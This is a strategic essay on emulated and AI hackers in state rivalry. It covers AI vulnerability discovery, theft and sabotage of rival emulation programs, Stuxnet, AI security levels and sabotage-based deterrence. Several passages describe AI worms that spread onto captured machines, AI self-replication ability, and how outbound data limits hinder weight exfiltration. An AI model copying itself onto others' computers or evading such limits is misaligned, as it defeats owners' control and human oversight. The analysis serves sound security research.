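Hackers who read code choose their inputs rather than drawing them at random. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a flaw that shows the difference. FFmpeg, a program that handles video for many internet services, divides each frame into numbered slices and keeps a table of which slice each part of the picture belongs to. The number 65,535 in that table marks a part that doesn't belong to any slice yet, but nothing stops a frame from having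 a slice with that number. When one does, the program treats an empty place as part of the picture and writes data where it shouldn't.

Real videos have only a handful of slices per frame, and random changes to them would almost never produce 65,536. Fuzzers therefore missed the flaw for 16 years, although FFmpeg is among the most heavily tested programs in the world. Somebody reading the code could notice that the slice counter has no upper limit while the table does. Human reviewers missed it too, until Anthropic's Mythos Preview found it. (It was not much of a prize for an attacker, since Carlini and colleagues think it would be hard to turn into a working exploit.)

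People who read code probably also need more work to find each new flaw, because they too find the obvious mistakes first. But the mistakes that are easy to find by reading differ from those that are easy to find by fuzzing. A new search method can therefore easily find flaws in code where the old one had almost stopped finding any, and a state that invented such methods might gain more than one that only added hackers.

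An attacker also benefits from finding the same flaws sooner. If a rival's testers would find a flaw in three years, a state using the same methods with a thousand times the effort would find it in about a day and could use it for most of the three years. This assumes that the rival does not increase its own effort. A later section covers Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe's model of what happens when both sides do.

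### Whether the supply runs out

Security experts have long disagreed about how many flaws remain in ordinary software. In the early 2000s Eric Rescorla looked for evidence that finding and fixing flaws was depleting the supply, and found little. In 2014 Dan Geer thought flaws were scarce enough for the US government to corner the market in them. Bruce Schneier thought they were plentiful but unevenly distributed, so that removing the ones that are easy to find still makes software much safer.

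Some evidence supports Geer. *A Rubicon* cites work by Andy Ozment and Stuart Schechter showing that code can gradually lose its flaws if it changes little and the same people look after it. Much software does not meet those conditions, because programmers keep adding to it and reuse old code in new products. Geer also cites Clark and colleagues' finding that attackers discover flaws sooner in code they already know, so reuse helps them.

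Ablon and Bogart cite an estimate of 3 to 20 bugs per thousand lines of code, falling by a factor of 10 or 100 after thorough review. At that rate, an operating system of ten million lines would have roughly 30,000 to 200,000 bugs before review and 300 to 20,000 afterwards. Only some of these would let an attacker in.

*An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems* (Spring, 2023) argues from the theory of computing that there are always more vulnerabilities to find. Alan Turing proved that no procedure can determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. Spring reasons that a procedure for listing all the insecure states of any program would also have to settle that question, so none can exist. Real computers have limited memory, unlike the machines in Turing's proof, but even a phone's memory has far too many possible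 states for anyone to check them all.

This argument shows that no method can certify every program as free of flaws. Proofs about particular programs and particular kinds of flaw are still possible, and Spring accepts them as useful. The argument also doesn't establish how much it costs to find flaws. Even if a program always has one more flaw, finding the next one may cost more than any state would pay.

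The overlap between two searches is an unreliable guide to how many flaws exist. Ecologists use overlap to estimate the number of fish in a lake. They catch and mark 100 fish, return them, catch another 100 and count the marked ones. If five have marks, the lake holds about 100 × 100 / 5 = 2,000 fish. Spring explains that this method fails for fuzzing because testers often can't tell whether two crashes come from the same flaw, and because the two catches are not independent. The same difficulty arises with human searchers. Overlap may be small because two teams looked in different places, even if flaws are scarce, or large because they used the same tools, even if flaws are plentiful.

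The newest evidence comes from OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers are known for their care about security. Ozment and Schechter had counted at most 0.033 reported vulnerabilities per thousand lines of its code. In 2026, Carlini and colleagues reported that Mythos Preview had found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD that lets an attacker crash machines over the internet. The flaw was already there when Ozment and Schechter published their study, so a falling number of reports may only show that searchers have found most of what they are able to find.

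That fits both sides of the dispute fairly well. Searchers of a given skill and method can run low on flaws to find, but better searchers can find more in the same code. Emulated hackers would be as good as the best person the state could scan, and people of that ability have been searching important software for decades.

### A million copies of one hacker

A hundred fresh copies of one hacker share the original's habits, so they lack the variety of a hundred talented hackers who differ in what they have studied and what they find suspicious. If the original always assumes that a certain library is safe, none of the copies will check it.

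A simple model shows how much this could matter. Suppose there is a probability *b* that a given flaw lies in a person's blind spot, where neither that person nor any copy will notice it. If it lies elsewhere, each copy has an independent probability *r* of finding it in a month. The chance that at least one of *N* copies finds it is

*P* = (1 − *b*) [1 − (1 − *r*)^*N*].

*P* cannot exceed 1 − *b*, however large *N* becomes. The table assumes that *b* is 50%, *r* is 20%, and different people have independent blind spots.

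| Hackers | Chance that at least one finds the flaw |
|---|---|
| One person | 10% |
| 10 copies of one person | 45% |
| 1,000,000 copies of one person | 50% |
| 10 copies each of five people | 95% |

Fifty minds copied from five people do far better here than a million copied from one. The real difference would be smaller, because hackers who took the same courses share some blind spots, and because a copy with enough time may learn to notice flaws it used to miss. The earlier estimate that an AI model has a 96% chance of succeeding at least once in thirty attempts may be too high for a similar reason, since it was calculated as if the attempts were independent.

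In practice, people searching the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, often find the same flaws. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) quotes Willy Tarreau as saying that the kernel's security list received two or three reports a week two years earlier and five to ten a day by the spring of 2026, most of them correct. For the first time, the list was also getting duplicates every day, from people using the same or slightly different AI tools. In May the kernel's chief developer, Linus Torvalds, complained of "enormous duplication", according to Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds*. The kernel's documentation now warns that several researchers using AI tend to find the same bug at about the same time, often on the same day.

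Ablon and Bogart had already noted that even deeply buried flaws could show a high overlap if many researchers used the same techniques. Tarreau and Torvalds give no rate to compare with the 5.76%, and they describe people reporting bugs rather than hoarding them. Still, a flaw that several people independently find on the same day is unlikely to stay secret for 6.9 years. Tom's Hardware reports that the kernel's developers now require people to report AI-found bugs publicly instead of through the private list.

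A state could make its copies less alike, most easily by giving them different places to look. Carlini and colleagues told each copy of their AI model to concentrate on a different file, so that they would not find the same bug hundreds of times. They first had the model rate every file from 1 to 5 for how likely it was to contain interesting bugs, and started with the most promising. This stops copies from repeating each other's work, but they still have the same blind spots whichever files they read. A copy that studies only one file may also miss flaws that arise from the way several files work together.

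A fixed division would also waste what the hackers learn as they search. Researchers told Ablon and Bogart that finding one bug usually leads to others, and that an experienced exploit developer may be able to find a flaw given only a hint that a certain library has one. Operators would therefore want to move copies towards each new discovery. They would also have to keep their hints from leaking, since a rival's defenders could use them just as well.

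Another way is to train the copies differently. At 1,000 times human speed, a year of study takes less than nine hours. One copy could study video formats, another the software that runs power stations, and a third mathematics that the original never learned. The state could then copy whichever proved most useful. But this works against Shulman's scheme of testing one saved mind and deleting its copies before experience changes them, because each differently trained copy would be a new mind to test. A security service that insisted on short-lived, uniform copies would be safer from betrayal but would probably find fewer flaws.

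Scanning several people gives the most variety, if the state can find them. It might choose people who learned to hack in different countries or trades over five graduates of the same military course. Ablon and Bogart suggest that adding researchers to a human team could help it find new and unusual flaws. *The Industrial Age of Hacking* (2020) reports evidence that human teams find bugs more effectively with a breadth-first approach, looking across many targets before studying any in depth. A large force of copies could do the same, and save its most specialised members for the targets worth their time.

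### What AI agents have found

Anyone who pays for the computing can run thousands of copies of an AI agent, so researchers can already test some of these ideas. Carlini and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, put a program and its source code on an isolated machine and asked an AI model to find a vulnerability. The model read the code, guessed where a flaw might be, ran the program to check, and reported either a bug with a demonstration or no bug. Another copy then judged whether each reported bug was real and important.

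About a thousand runs on OpenBSD cost under $20,000 in total. Besides the 27-year-old flaw, they produced several dozen other findings, so the average finding cost a few hundred dollars. The run that found the 27-year-old flaw cost less than $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run it would be. Several hundred runs on FFmpeg cost roughly $10,000 and found several important flaws in addition to the 16-year-old one.

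A few hundred dollars is very little for a state, even if most findings are useless for breaking in. Crashing a machine is much easier than taking control of it, which is what an attacker usually wants. A usable exploit would therefore cost more, though Carlini and colleagues do not give an average.

Large numbers of reports are useful only if somebody can tell the real flaws from the imaginary ones. For mistakes in how a program handles memory, software can do this almost perfectly. An earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, sent 112 such reports to the makers of Firefox, and all were correct. Other kinds of flaw take more judgement to check. According to Anthropic's dashboard (Anthropic, 2026), its models had produced 37,966 candidate vulnerabilities in open-source software by 2 November 2026. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 94.2% as real.

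That percentage includes bugs that somebody had already reported and bugs that the developers do not intend to fix. The models also tend to overrate the severity of what they find. In May, Anthropic reported on 1,752 findings that Mythos Preview had rated high or critical in severity. Reviewers, mostly from outside firms, found that 90.6% were real, but only 62.4% deserved one of those ratings. An attacker could tolerate many more errors than this, since a false report wastes only the time it takes to test it, and an attacker does not have to report bugs to the developers.

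Human reviewers had checked about a sixth of the candidate flaws, and Anthropic says their work limits how fast it can disclose them. A state that copied only its bug-hunters would soon have the same problem, so it would also need to copy the people who check the results.

In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (June 2026), Schneier rejected the idea that Mythos finds flaws better than other models, and complained that Anthropic had released too few details for others to check its data. By November, Anthropic's findings had led to 230 entries in CVE, the standard public catalogue of vulnerabilities, including flaws in the Linux kernel and in OpenSSL, which encrypts much of the traffic on the internet. These entries confirm that the models find real flaws in important software, but they do not show whether a rival model would have found the same ones.

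Anthropic's comparison of its own models suggests that a better searcher can achieve more than a larger number of weaker ones. Carlini and colleagues ran each model once on each of roughly 7,000 entry points, the places where a program accepts input, in about a thousand open-source projects. Opus 4.6 caused 250 to 275 crashes, nearly all minor. Mythos Preview caused 595 minor crashes and took complete control of ten programs, which Opus never did. Opus wrote working exploits for known Firefox flaws only twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so 181 times when they repeated the experiment. Mythos Preview was a newer model with generally better reasoning and programming, and Anthropic had not trained it specifically for hacking.

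More computing also helps a given model, though with diminishing returns. AISI found that success on its cyber tasks rises roughly with the logarithm of the token budget, so each further gain requires multiplying the budget again. Tasks that models solved only after the limit was raised from 10 million to 50 million tokens made up about 8% of all the tasks. Newer models gained more from large budgets than older ones.

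AISI also compared the fewest tokens that any of 11 models needed for a task with the time a human expert would take. Across 78 cyber tasks and 211 programming tasks, problems that take people longer also take more tokens. The Decoder reports that the relationship follows a power law, so each doubling of the human time multiplies the tokens by the same factor. Individual tasks vary a good deal around this trend. The tasks also have known solutions, whereas real software may have no more flaws to find.

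According to The Decoder, AISI found that extra computing helps most when agents can check their own work, for instance by running code or testing an exploit, and hardly at all when feedback is late or missing. Copies of a hacker would probably show the same pattern. Thousands of them could search for memory errors, because a machine can immediately check whether each has succeeded. They would be less useful for finding flaws that appear only on a particular company's network, where they can't test their guesses in private.

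### How emulated people would differ

An AI model has read far more than any person, including the manuals of obscure programs and published accounts of old flaws. An emulated hacker would know one person's specialities well but little about many other subjects. Copies of a single person might therefore do worse than AI agents at surveying thousands of unfamiliar programs for flaws, until the copies had studied.

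People learn from their own work better than agents like those at Anthropic, which started each run afresh. An emulated hacker who spent what felt like five years on one operating system would remember its dead ends, and so would its copies. The returns to effort might then fall more slowly than they do for repeated attempts by an AI agent, because each search would draw on the ones before it. How much more slowly is unknown, and even brilliant specialists eventually run short of new ideas about a program they have studied for years.

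The cost of AI searches is also a poor guide to the cost of searches by emulated hackers. Anthropic's runs on OpenBSD averaged less than $20 each. Nobody knows what an hour of emulated thought would cost, but the first emulations would probably need very expensive hardware, and a state might have only a few emulations for some time. It could then run far fewer searches than an AI company can today.

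AI agents also improve with each new model, and the Firefox results show how large one such step can be. An emulated person improves only by learning, or through whatever changes researchers are willing to make to a human mind. If emulation is still decades away, AI agents will have searched most important software many times before the first emulated hacker exists, and defenders will have used them too. The flaws left for emulated hackers would mostly be ones those agents had missed. A state would then benefit most from emulating people who search very differently from an AI, and copying them would help only as long as they kept finding flaws that AI agents missed.

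## Breaking into a rival's emulation program

The value of a security flaw depends on which systems it opens. For a state that leads in brain emulation, some of the most valuable systems would belong to a rival's emulation program, the project to build, run and improve its emulations. Hackers who got in could learn how far the rival had come, steal its work or delay the program.

### What an emulation program holds

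| Part of the program | What a thief gains | What a saboteur could do |
|---|---|---|
| Brain scans | A scanned person, without the work of scanning | Introduce small errors, so that emulations fail for no obvious reason |
| Emulation software | The means to run its own scans | Hide a fault that affects every emulation |
| Trained minds | Skilled workers who can start at once | Spoil a saved mind, and so all its later copies |
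| Research results | Knowledge of which methods work and which have failed | Falsify results and send researchers the wrong way |
| Computers | Processing time | Damage them and halt the work until replacements arrive |

*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* explains that an emulation needs both a scan of a particular brain's wiring and a functional model, which describes how neurons compute and change. A thief who stole only one would have to produce the other. Stealing a trained emulation would save the most work, because someone else has already done the scanning and training, but the thief would still need software and computers that can run it.

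### Learning how far the rival has come

To judge a rival's progress, an intruder would look for test results, equipment orders and messages between researchers. These files are small and many people have to read them, so they are kept on ordinary office machines. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang write in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that a single zero-day vulnerability in the iPhone or in the workplace messaging program Slack would be enough to spy on most companies' AI projects.

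Knowing how far behind its rival is could help the leader a great deal. Salamon hoped that a state four years ahead would use its lead to make emulations safe. If that state wrongly believed its rival was only one year behind, it might skip precautions it had time for. A leader that wrongly believed it had four years might lose the race while still testing.

The rival could mislead a spy on purpose. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) includes "canary traps", false information that an organisation plants to reveal who is leaking, among the protections for valuable research. Reports from inside an emulation program would also go out of date quickly. A program that had just got its first fast emulations might do a year's thinking in a week, so last month's report would badly understate its progress.

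### Why theft helps the follower more

Suppose the leader has done ten years' worth of work and the follower six. If the follower steals everything and can use three-quarters of what it lacked, the gap shrinks from four years to one. If the leader steals everything from the follower, it mostly gets work it has already done. It might still find something useful where the follower tried another approach, such as a cheaper way to prepare brain tissue for the microscope.

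So the leader would gain mainly from what it learned and from slowing its rivals down, while its own program would be its rivals' best target. They would have no emulated hackers at first, but they would have human hackers, AI agents and money for bribes. A successful theft could also give them emulated hackers, if they could run what they stole.

How soon a follower benefits from a theft depends on what it steals. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues compare stealing an AI model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, with stealing the methods behind it. A thief can use the weights immediately. The methods take longer to become useful and require computers, data and engineers, but they can improve every model the thief builds afterwards. Similarly, stealing a saved mind would give a follower many copies of one skilled worker, whereas stealing the method for scanning and running brains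 would let it emulate its own citizens.

### How long a mind takes to copy

A petabyte is a million gigabytes, or 8 × 10<sup>15</sup> bits. Over a link that carries 10 gigabits per second, it takes

8 × 10<sup>15</sup> / 10<sup>10</sup> = 800,000 seconds,

or about nine days. Nobody knows how many petabytes an emulation would fill, because nobody knows how much biological detail it needs. Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 roadmap, from the Future of Humanity Institute, estimates the storage for several levels of detail. The table adds the copying times.

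| What the thief copies | Size (petabytes) | Time at 10 gigabits per second |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons, their connections and a few numbers for each connection | 8 | 74 days |
| The same brain with the electrical state of each small part of every neuron | 10 | 93 days |
| The same again with the amounts of about a hundred chemicals in each part | 1,000 | 25 years |
| A complete three-dimensional microscope image of the brain | 1,000,000 | 25,000 years |

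The roadmap calls such figures "quite debatable", and *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* puts the wiring of a human brain at only about two petabytes, which would take roughly 20 days to transfer. But on any of these estimates, stealing a finished emulation would be far easier than stealing the microscope images used to build it.

A faster connection would shorten these times, but an intruder who wants to escape notice has to use less of it. At 1% of the 10-gigabit link, each petabyte takes two and a half years. An AI model of one terabyte, a thousandth of a petabyte, would take 13 minutes at full speed, so size would protect emulations much better than it protects today's AI models. It would not protect the research results, because a report on how to run an emulation might be a smaller file than a photograph.

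An insider could carry the data out on drives, but ten petabytes would fill more than 330 hard drives of 30 terabytes each. If the rival further trained a mind that the thief had already copied, the thief could try to copy only the parts that had changed, which might be much less data.

The follower would then need computers to run what it had stolen. The roadmap estimates that an emulation with simple neurons needs about 10<sup>18</sup> operations per second to run as fast as a living brain, which is roughly what the largest supercomputers of the mid-2020s could do. The version with detailed electrical states needs ten thousand times as many. Without machines of that size, either its own or seized from others, the follower could store the mind but run it only very slowly.

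### Whether stolen work is usable

Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli doubt that theft can close a technological gap. They argue in *Why China has not Caught up yet* (2018) that modern weapons have become so complex that copying them is harder than it was a century ago, despite global trade and cyber espionage. Their two cases are Germany's attempt to match the British navy between 1890 and 1915 and China's attempt to imitate American stealth fighters.

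Much of the necessary skill is tacit, meaning that people have it but haven't written it down. In an interview with Gady (2019), *Andrea and Mauro Gilli on Why China Can't Steal Its Way*, Andrea Gilli says this knowledge is spread across thousands of people, so a country could not get it by kidnapping one key engineer. Mauro Gilli adds that stolen designs may be out of date or leave out how to make a material. A jet engine can fail because its metal is slightly impure or its cooling holes are slightly the wrong width. China had worked on such engines since the 1980s and spent more than $20 billion on them in the decade before the interview, but its most advanced ones still exploded in ground tests.

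The Gillis accept that theft can sometimes matter a great deal. In a Washington Post article, they cite the engineers of the F-117 stealth aircraft, who estimated that the last tenth of the work accounted for 40% of the cost. For a country that has almost finished, one stolen detail about a material might be decisive. The Diplomat's *From the Dreadnought to Modern Stealth* (2019) objects that many military technologies are much easier to master than stealth fighters, so the Gillis' cases may make imitation look harder than it usually is.

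An emulation program would have some of both kinds of technology. Slicing a brain thinly enough, staining it and imaging it without losing a piece seems similar to jet engine work, in which people learn by ruining many samples. Software is easier to copy, because a stolen copy behaves exactly like the original on the same kind of machine. Someone who stole a finished emulation and the software to run it could skip the slicing and staining.

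Unlike a stolen blueprint, a stolen emulation of an engineer would also include tacit skill: everything the engineer can do, even the parts the engineer could never explain. Kidnapping one person would not capture a program's knowledge, because it is spread over thousands of people, but a program that ran its whole staff as emulations would have those thousands on its disks. At ten petabytes each, a thousand of them would take about 250 years to copy over the 10-gigabit link. A thief would have to choose a few people, or find a program whose staff were mostly copies of a few originals.

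The thief could still fail to get the first stolen emulation running, because it would have to do so without the emulation's help and the skill of running emulations may itself be tacit. The stolen person may also refuse to help. An engineer loyal to the first state could lie, work slowly or introduce faults. The thief could try to deceive the engineer by running the emulation in a simulated copy of its old office with what seem to be its usual tasks, or could question one copy after another until an approach worked. A loyal emulation might have prepared for this, for instance by agreeing with its employers on a signal that only they could give.

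### Stuxnet

The remaining aim is delay. Stuxnet is the best-known case of one state using software to delay another's secret program. It damaged centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium, at Iran's Natanz plant. No government has officially admitted making it, but in 2012 David Sanger of the *New York Times* reported, from interviews with officials, that the United States and Israel had built it together in an operation that began in 2006.

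According to Sanger, they started by getting a program into the plant's computers that mapped the control system and sent the map back. They then practised on centrifuges of the same design, which Libya had handed over when it gave up its own nuclear program. American laboratories ran the sabotage code on these until the machines broke. Sanger writes that officials laid the wreckage of one on a table in the White House to show President Bush that the plan could work.

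The control system at Natanz had no connection to the internet. The code apparently got in on USB sticks and on the computers of engineers who worked there. Security researchers later found that it used four zero-days in Windows. One version closed valves so that gas built up in the centrifuges. Another made them spin much too fast and then slowed them almost to a stop. The operators' screens still showed normal readings, so Iranian engineers could blame bad parts or their own mistakes.

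In the summer of 2010 the code spread to computers outside Iran, and a security company in Belarus discovered it. The Institute for Science and International Security, a research group in Washington, estimated from inspectors' reports that Iran had replaced about 1,000 of its roughly 9,000 centrifuges around the end of 2009.

Experts still disagree about how much time Iran lost. American officials told Sanger that the operation had set the program back a year and a half to two years. Ivanka Barzashka argued in the *RUSI Journal* in 2013 that the evidence for a serious effect was circumstantial, and that Iran's capacity to enrich uranium had grown during the period of the attack. Centrifuges of this type often broke without sabotage, and Iran had spares. Nobody can observe how quickly the plant would have expanded without Stuxnet.

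Even by the officials' estimate, the attackers spent more time on the operation than Iran lost because of it. Emulated hackers could have written the code much sooner, but they would still have had to find centrifuges, spin them until they broke, and wait for somebody to plug in a USB stick.

### Sabotaging research

The leader could test its sabotage more easily than the attackers of Natanz could, because its own emulation program already gives it the equivalent of the Libyan centrifuges. If it also stole the rival's software, it could test a hidden fault on its own computers in hours or days. Espionage would therefore come before sabotage, as it did at Natanz.

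Sabotage is also easier to hide in research than in a factory, because experiments often fail. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that the results of training an AI model are hard to predict even when nothing is wrong, so hackers could degrade the process without arousing suspicion. If a rival's emulated mouse couldn't find its way through a maze that the living mouse knew well, its makers would probably suspect the scan, the model of the neurons and the computers long before they suspected an intruder.

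Those researchers could partly protect themselves by comparing the emulation with recordings of the living animal, keeping the original microscope images on drives with no network connection, and running the same mind at two sites to see whether the results agree. A saboteur would have to alter several of these recordings, images and runs in the same way to deceive them for long.

The delay from covert sabotage is easy to estimate if somebody knows the inputs. Let *w* be the share of the program's work that the sabotage wastes, *d* the time until the victim discovers it, and *r* the time the victim then spends checking and repairing. The delay is about

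*w* × *d* + *r*.

If the sabotage wastes 30% of the work for a year and repairs take two months, the program loses 3.6 + 2 = 5.6 months. More severe sabotage can cause a shorter delay. Wasting 90% of the work would probably alert the researchers within weeks, and if they discovered the sabotage after one month, the program would lose 0.9 + 2 = 2.9 months.

Distrust can make *r* larger than repairs alone would. Sanger reports that Iranian staff stopped trusting their instruments and stationed people inside the plant to radio back what they saw. If an emulation program's staff could no longer trust their scans, they might have to image whole brains again, which would be slow physical work.

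If a leader's emulations ran at a thousand times human speed, they would experience 5.6 months as more than 450 years. But a victim that discovered an attack would learn what to guard against, and the next attack would have to work differently. A later section considers whether the leader could turn the extra time into lasting power.

### Isolation, insiders and security levels

Disconnecting an emulation program from the internet is not enough to protect it, as Natanz shows. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) counts Iran's nuclear program among the organisations that suffered severe breaches despite investing heavily in security. The study draws on interviews with 32 experts and lists 38 ways to steal an AI model, from guessing passwords to an armed break-in. It defines five levels of security by the attackers each could probably stop.

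| Security level | Attackers it could probably stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professional hackers who make a moderate effort or have no particular target |
| 3 | Organised criminals, and disloyal employees |
| 4 | Leading intelligence agencies in most of their routine operations |
| 5 | The most capable states in most of their top-priority operations |

A state's emulation program would need level 5, because its rivals would make breaking into it a top priority. RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet reach that level. Some of the experts thought the measures for level 3 would stop anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. A speaker in *Security*, a 2025 talk on protecting AI models, guessed that most leading AI companies were between levels 2 and 3.

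In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) have since drafted more concrete requirements for level 5, which they hope AI companies can meet by 2028 or 2029. A company would keep its models on a network with no outside connections, inside smaller enclaves that run only approved code. Hardware would limit how much data could leave an enclave each day, so a thief could not get a whole model out even if nobody noticed the attempt. According to RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026), builders could already use proven technology to construct level 5 sites for running finished models. These sites would have fixed software and very limited connections, which would suit trained emulations better than they would suit a laboratory that changes its software every day.

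The limit on outgoing data would work especially well for emulations because their files are so large. At one megabit per second, a petabyte would take about 250 years to leave, no matter how skilled the thief was, while a researcher's message would still go out in a moment. But the owner could no longer send a fresh copy of an emulated hacker to another site over the network either. Thiergart and colleagues propose that companies move large files between enclaves on encrypted drives.

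Other parts of level 5 look weaker against emulated attackers. The draft assumes an operation comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion. A thousand emulated hackers running at a hundred times human speed could do as much thinking in 11 days as those experts could in three years. But the draft also assumes the attacker has the secret access that intelligence agencies have built up over decades, which the emulated hackers could not get by thinking alone.

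The leader would also struggle to protect its own hackers, who have to work on the internet. In 2024, RAND considered it infeasible to protect a model from the most capable states while it interacts with the internet. The leader could divide the work so that some emulations look for flaws and write exploits in isolation. The finished exploits would be small enough to pass the limit on outgoing data. Other emulations would carry out the attacks online, where a rival might capture them, so the leader would want them to know as little as possible about the rest of the program.

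Isolation does not stop people who are already inside. The experts Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted thought that even weak attackers could often get research secrets through people. Staff can take a bribe or say too much at a party. The main remedy is to divide the secrets so that no employee knows all of them. At the highest security level, the study adds government-style vetting, travel restrictions, a ban on remote work and living quarters on site. Some experts doubted that the gain in security would justify the harm to research.

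Emulated staff would bear many of these restrictions more easily. They already live on site and can't leave to meet a foreign agent. Their employers could also test their loyalty in the ways Shulman describes. But if one disloyal person deceived the testers, every copy of that person would be disloyal too. Dividing the secrets among a thousand copies would not protect them then, since all the copies might be willing to pass on their share.

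### Deterrence by sabotage

If secret projects are hard to protect, the threat of sabotage might keep any state from trying to dominate the others. Hendrycks and colleagues make this argument about AI projects, and call the standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after nuclear mutual assured destruction. They argue that if a state saw a rival getting close to AI vastly better than humans, it would fear for its survival, whether the rival kept control of that AI or lost it. The threatened state would therefore disable the project first, and since every state would expect this, none would try.

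They describe a series of increasingly serious actions. A state would begin by spying and then move to covert sabotage, such as corrupting a model or making its chips fail more often. Next would come open cyberattacks on data centres or their power supply, then missiles, and finally threats against targets unrelated to AI. They doubt that a state could protect itself by building underground, because construction would take three to five times as long, the cost could reach several hundred billion dollars, and hackers and insiders could still get in.

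Hendrycks and colleagues believe that the great powers are already in this situation. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, doubts it. Deterrence works only if a state believes that its rivals will act, and governments have often failed to act in clearer cases. North Korea bet correctly that nobody would go far enough to stop it from getting nuclear weapons. A government may also fail to recognise the decisive moment, or prefer not to recognise it. Hendrycks and colleagues propose that states agree in advance on what each step of the ladder means. That could make the threat more believable, but it wouldn't make a hesitant government willing to carry it out.

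Rivals would also have to find the project. Large data centres are easy to see today, but Mowshowitz notes that a state could hide its work if it accepted some loss of efficiency. Hendrycks and colleagues answer that the threat of sabotage would let states demand inspections. They suggest that an AI system could examine a site's code and tell inspectors only whether the site was keeping to the agreed limits, without revealing its secrets. This would be much less useful for hidden sites than for declared ones.

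Mowshowitz also fears that an attack on data centres would lead to full-scale war, while sabotage mild enough to avoid war might gain only a few months. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to build data centres far from cities and to develop better cyberattacks, so that nobody needs to use missiles. They don't expect the standoff to last forever, but think it gives states time to work out how to check on one another. That is a reasonable answer if states use the time, but otherwise the saboteurs have to succeed again every few months against a target that learns from each attack.

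Much of this would carry over to emulation, which rivals could probably see coming. The first human emulation would also be a more definite event than the arrival of superintelligence, so governments might agree more easily on what they would not tolerate. Sabotage would be most effective before that event. Afterwards, the program could keep copies of a saved mind in several vaults, so destroying its computers would only delay it until it found new ones. An attack at that stage might also kill people, if an emulation counts as a person and has no backup.

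However, the deterrence would be less mutual, because the leader's emulated hackers could sabotage a follower's program and help protect the leader's own, while the follower's human hackers might achieve little in return. The follower could still recruit insiders or fire missiles. A large advantage in hacking might therefore push a frightened rival towards the most dangerous options, because the milder ones no longer worked.

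## Stolen computers as hardware for more emulated minds

Hackers who break into a rival's computers can also use them to run their own software. Criminals already do this to mine cryptocurrency, which is called cryptojacking. An emulated hacker could run a copy of itself on a captured computer, if the computer was powerful enough, and the copy could then capture another. This way, a state might get many more hackers than its own hardware could run.

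AI agents can already run on stolen computers on a small scale. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) describes a worm (a program that spreads by copying itself to other machines) that uses a freely downloadable language model to plan a different attack for each target. It runs the model on machines it has already captured, so each new infection costs the attacker nothing extra. On a test network of Linux and Windows machines and smart devices, it spread through weaknesses common in company networks.

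According to *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026), AISI's measure of AI models' ability to replicate themselves rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025, though no model tried to do so spontaneously. A state's emulated hackers would copy themselves under orders, but an emulated human mind would need a far larger computer than these models do.

### Whether computing time can be owned

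In *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, Eckersley and Sandberg (2014) link the danger of emulation to the balance between attackers and defenders in computer security. They conclude that emulation looks comparatively safe if owners can enforce their rights to their processors' time, but is more likely to destabilise relations between states if that time is ultimately easy to steal.

Without theft, a state can run only as many emulations as its own computers can hold, and its rivals can estimate that number and build more computers themselves. If computers are easy to steal, the number depends on hacking skill instead, and a state with a small lead could extend it by taking its rivals' computers. *Link; Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, a forum post about the paper, mentions an "intriguing and disturbing" scenario called "The Attacker Always Wins". If attackers did always win, every state would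 have a reason to attack before its rivals did.

Eckersley and Sandberg also think emulation would be safer if it came sooner, because slower processors would make its effects more gradual. Sandberg's *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development* (2014) helps to explain this. It generated 100,000 scenarios from guesses about computing, brain scanning and neuroscience, and recorded which of the three became good enough last. Computing power came last in 56% of the successful scenarios, neuroscience in 35% and scanning in 8%.

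If computing power is the last requirement for brain emulation to be met, a million dollars will pay for at most one emulation, and perhaps only a thousandth of one, so the first projects can run very few. If neuroscience or scanning is last, computers will have become cheaper in the meantime, and the same million might run hundreds of emulations from the start. In extreme scenarios it might run billions, though Sandberg is unsure how seriously to take those. This surplus of computing power would also help thieves, because many more computers would be worth capturing.

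Eckersley and Sandberg make the weaker prediction that emulation may be safer if people scan brains before fully understanding them, since this would increase the initial population of emulations.

Eckersley and Sandberg's advice on openness also depends on security. Publishing the technology appears to make it safer if the computers that run emulations can be kept secure, but may make it more dangerous if insecurity is deep and unavoidable. One plausible reason is that open methods stop any state from getting far ahead, but also give anyone who steals an emulation the software to run it. Eckersley and Sandberg tentatively favour open science and open-source software because there are some arguments that computers can be secured.

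### Whether the first project could pull ahead by trade

A leader would have less need to steal computers if its emulations could earn the money to buy them. Shulman and the economist Hanson argued about this online in November 2008.

Hanson doubted that the first successful project could be much more than a year ahead of its closest competitor. Projects would then try to make emulations cheaper, mostly through many small improvements, and start selling them once they cost substantially less than human workers. Information would leak and rivals would catch up. A leading nation might dominate the world as much as Britain once did, but he did not expect it to take over.

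Shulman thought the leader would do better to keep its emulations and have them improve the technology. He described this with three quantities. Let *s* be the researcher-years already spent on improving emulations, *h* the project's hardware, and *e* the number of emulated researchers that one unit of hardware can run. Then

d*s*/d*t* = *h* × *e*(*s*).

Each improvement raises *e*, so more researchers can work on the next one. If *e* rises in proportion to the stock of research *s*, then *s* doubles at regular intervals, and ten times the hardware cuts the doubling time to a tenth. If *e* rises only with the square root of *s*, then *s* eventually grows with the square of elapsed time, which is much slower than regular doubling. Nobody knows which pattern real research would follow.

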